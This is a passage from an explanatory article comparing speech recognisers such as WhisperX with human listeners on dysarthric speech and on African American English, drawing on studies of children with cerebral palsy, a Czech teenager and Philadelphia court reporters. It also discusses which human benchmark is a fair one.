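Recognisers without such adaptation can also do better than strangers. Choi, Moya-Galé and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Intelligibility Assessment in Children With Dysarthria*, recorded 20 children aged 4 to 17 with cerebral palsy. Each child repeated 14 recorded phrases and sentences of four to seven words, such as "Buy Bobby a puppy". The researchers recruited 168 adults online, who practised on four recordings of another child, played each test recording at most twice and typed what they thought the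 child said. About nine people listened to each child. The table shows the average percentage of words that people and machines got right.

| Transcriber | Words correct (%) |
|---|---|
| WhisperX-large | 48.2 |
| WhisperX-medium | 46.0 |
| Human listeners | 39.0 |
| WhisperX-small | 38.9 |
| Google Cloud | 30.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 5.6 |

WhisperX is a version of Whisper. Choi and colleagues expected every recogniser to do worse than the listeners, but the two larger versions of Whisper did better and the small one tied. Three of the five systems therefore reached parity by the definition used for the telephone calls, even though each got more than half the words wrong.

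On a scale from 0 to 100, the scores had standard deviations of about 40 points for both the listeners and the WhisperX models. A spread that large suggests that both got many sentences almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong. The listeners and the models also tended to fail on the same speech, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the listeners and WhisperX-medium. Stolcke and Droppo had found a similar pattern among telephone callers, and these results extend it to dysarthria.

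*Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech* (Zhang, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) compares how well human listeners and speech recognisers understand the read and spontaneous speech of one Dutch speaker with severe dysarthria. Listeners and three unadapted recognisers, including Whisper large-v3 and Google's Chirp 3, all averaged word error rates above 70%. After fine-tuning on the speaker's recordings, the recognisers made fewer errors than the listeners, but their error rates were still above 23%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as getting closer to useful for everyday communication.

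### Listeners who know the speaker

Relatives and carers often understand a speaker when strangers do not. According to Choi and colleagues, how much a listener understands depends partly on familiarity with the speaker, with dysarthria and with the test sentences, and on the listener's age, hearing and attitude.

*Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* reports how well listeners understood the Czech teenager who recorded the scripted conversations. The teenager has severe dysarthria and breathes through an opening in the windpipe. Eight Czech speakers who did not know the teenager and four of the teenager's assistants transcribed 25 recordings of one to three words each. The table shows their character error rates (CER).

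| Transcriber | CER (%) |
|---|---|
| Eight strangers, average | 118.2 |
| Four assistants, average | 70.8 |
| Personalised recogniser | 56.5 |
| Best of the four assistants | 42.3 |

The strangers' error rate is above 100% because they typed many letters that were not in the answer, which means they were guessing. The assistants did much better, although they also got most of the speech wrong. The best assistant was one of the researchers who had put the recordings together, so this person had an idea of what the speaker was likely to say and was used to listening without seeing the speaker's face. The other three assistants had an average error rate of about 80%.

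Those three are probably much better at understanding the teenager in daily life, where they can read lips, watch gestures and check whether they have understood. They could do none of this in the test. Microsoft's transcribers had also worked without context in 2016, but the Czech assistants lost much more by doing so. The recogniser's lead over them is also not very secure, because it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046) and rests on 25 short recordings.

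### Court reporters and African American English

How hard an accent or dialect is to understand depends on the listener. In *A study on native American English speech recognition by Indian listeners* (2021), people from India transcribed American English read aloud in voices that would not have sounded unusual to an American. They got 51% of the sentences exactly right when the words were familiar and only 26% when the words were unfamiliar.

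Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested court reporters in *Testifying While Black*. Court reporters in the United States have to pass a certification test at 95% or 98% accuracy, depending on the certifying organisation. In a blog post of the same name about the study, Jones and Kalbfeld explain that the certification test is based mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges.

The study tested 27 Philadelphia court reporters, a third of the official pool. Nine native speakers of African American English from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech. The sentences contained 13 features of the dialect, alone or in combination, such as the habitual "be" and the missing "is" in "he a delivery man". For each sentence, the reporters heard a warning tone, the sentence twice, and then ten seconds of silence. They had to transcribe the sentence and paraphrase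 it in "classroom English", though paraphrasing is not part of their job.

| Measure | Result (%) |
|---|---|
| Words transcribed correctly | 82.9 |
| Sentences transcribed correctly | 59.5 |
| Sentences paraphrased correctly | 33 |
| Transcriptions with a changed who, what, when or where | 31 |

None of the 27 reached 95%. "He don't be in that neighborhood" became "We going to be in this neighborhood", which names different people and reverses the meaning. Some reporters got every word right and still gave the wrong paraphrase, so a perfect transcript does not prove that the transcriber understood. (The blog post also says that the reporters failed to paraphrase 77% of the time, which does not fit the 33%.)

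The researchers chose sentences for their dialect features, so ordinary testimony would probably contain fewer difficult passages. But the reporters said the sound was better than in court and that they had more than enough time. The 17% of words they got wrong can't be compared with the error rates of commercial services on interviews with Black Americans, because the recordings are too different. The result does show that professional transcription can be a weak standard for this dialect.

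Black reporters did not do significantly better than white reporters. There was weak evidence that Black reporters coped better with the accent, but they still had trouble with the grammar. Jones and Kalbfeld suggest that neighbourhood and attitudes matter, since some Black reporters made a point of saying that they did not talk like that.

Neighbours of the nine speakers would presumably have understood nearly all of the sentences, so the recordings were clear enough, but the reporters didn't know the dialect. A fair human standard for an accent or dialect is a transcriber who knows it, as Beck and colleagues required for their call-centre recordings. For severe dysarthria there may be no such person, because even the people closest to the speaker miss a lot when they have only the audio.

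### Three different targets

Zhang and colleagues' results before fine-tuning show the problem with using strangers as the standard. Both the listeners and the recognisers had word error rates above 70%, so a company could have said that its product was in the same range as human listeners even though nobody could have used it to dictate a letter.

A 2022 experiment on Parkinson's disease, *Automatic Assessment of Intelligibility in Noise in Parkinson Disease*, scored speech recognition by this kind of parity. Three listeners transcribed sentences recorded from people with the disease, and the recogniser succeeded on a sentence if it got at least as many words right as the listeners did on average. According to Choi and colleagues, Google's service succeeded with a probability of 0.80. Under this rule, a blank transcript succeeds whenever none of the three listeners got a word right. The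 rule makes sense if the aim is to imitate listeners, but success under it is weak evidence of whether the speaker can use the service.

The score also depends on where the reference transcript comes from. Listeners wrote the references for the telephone test. If they did the same for a speaker with 6% intelligibility, the reference would be mostly gaps and mistakes. The speakers in UA-Speech read from a list, and the children in Choi and colleagues' study repeated set sentences, so the researchers know the intended words and can score both people and machines against them.

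Scoring against known words also has a drawback. If a child is supposed to say "three little pink pigs" but says "pig" for the last word, a recogniser that writes "pig" is marked wrong under Choi and colleagues' rules, although it transcribed the sound correctly. This is still the right way to score dictation, since people dictating want the word they meant.

In free conversation, only the speaker can say what the words were. An expert listener wrote the reference transcripts for the Czech teenager's answers to open questions. Those recordings can't be used to show that a recogniser understands the teenager better than that listener does, because every difference between their transcripts is counted as the recogniser's error. Speakers can avoid this problem by correcting their own transcripts, as the German speaker did in Huber and colleagues' experiment, but this takes them a lot of time.

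Accuracy on atypical speech can therefore be judged against one of three targets: the accuracy of a transcriber who does not know the speaker, that of one who does, or a fixed error rate at which the system is good enough to use. The Czech recogniser easily met the first target and only partly met the second, and it was much less accurate than recognisers can be on ordinary speech. When another person without a speech impairment recorded the same scripted conversations, a version of Whisper trained on Czech had a character error rate of 20%, compared with 43% for the personalised system on the teenager's recordings.

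Whether it is harder for a dictation program to be usable or to match a stranger's understanding depends on the speaker. Suppose a program is usable if it gets no more than 10% of words wrong. For a UA-Speech speaker with 95% intelligibility, a program with 8% errors is usable but worse than a stranger. For a speaker with 6% intelligibility, a program with 60% errors is far better than a stranger but still unusable. A company that reported only how its program compares with strangers would make it look worse than it should in the first case and much better in the second.

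Alsayegh and Masood chose the fixed target for their test of commercial services. They left out TORGO's speakers without dysarthria because someone choosing an assistive product needs to know how accurate it is for people with dysarthria, not how much less accurate it is for them than for other people.

### Whether to compare with people at all

The best reason to test listeners is to find out how much information the sound contains. If a relative understands a recording that the recogniser gets wrong, a better recogniser could find the words. If even the people who know the speaker best fail, more work on the sound alone may achieve little. The Czech researchers reached this conclusion about their own system and suggested adding lip-reading or the earlier part of the conversation.

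If a listener recognises a word, it can be recovered from the recording, but a word that listeners miss may still be recoverable. The fine-tuned Dutch recognisers got more words right than the listeners, so the recordings must have contained information that the listeners did not use.

A speech pathologist who uses a recogniser to check whether therapy has made a child easier to understand needs one that makes mistakes on the same speech that people misunderstand, so a more accurate recogniser is not always better. In Choi and colleagues' study, Google's service got fewer words right than the human listeners did, but of the five systems, its accuracy best matched the listeners' ratings of how easy the children were to understand. A personalised recogniser would be a poor choice for this purpose because it can learn to transcribe speech that strangers still find unintelligible.

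Even a fixed accuracy target is hard to set without knowing how well people understand the speaker. A letter error rate of 43% or more would be unacceptable to most users, but the Czech teenager finds the system helpful and said "it really understands me" most of the time. The teenager's fastest alternative with strangers is typing on a phone with their nose. The system takes about 2.5 seconds to respond, which would annoy most people, but human listeners usually need longer to work out what the teenager said.

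A developer who compares a speech recogniser with human listeners can choose the listeners. On the same 25 Czech recordings, the same recogniser could make half as many errors as strangers but a third more than the best assistant. The developer can also choose the listeners' task. Choi and colleagues' listeners could play a recording no more than twice, and the Czech assistants could not see the speaker or ask for a word to be repeated. People understand less under such conditions than they would face to face, so a recogniser can make fewer errors than the listeners in a test and still be a worse way for the speaker to get a message across than talking to someone who knows them.
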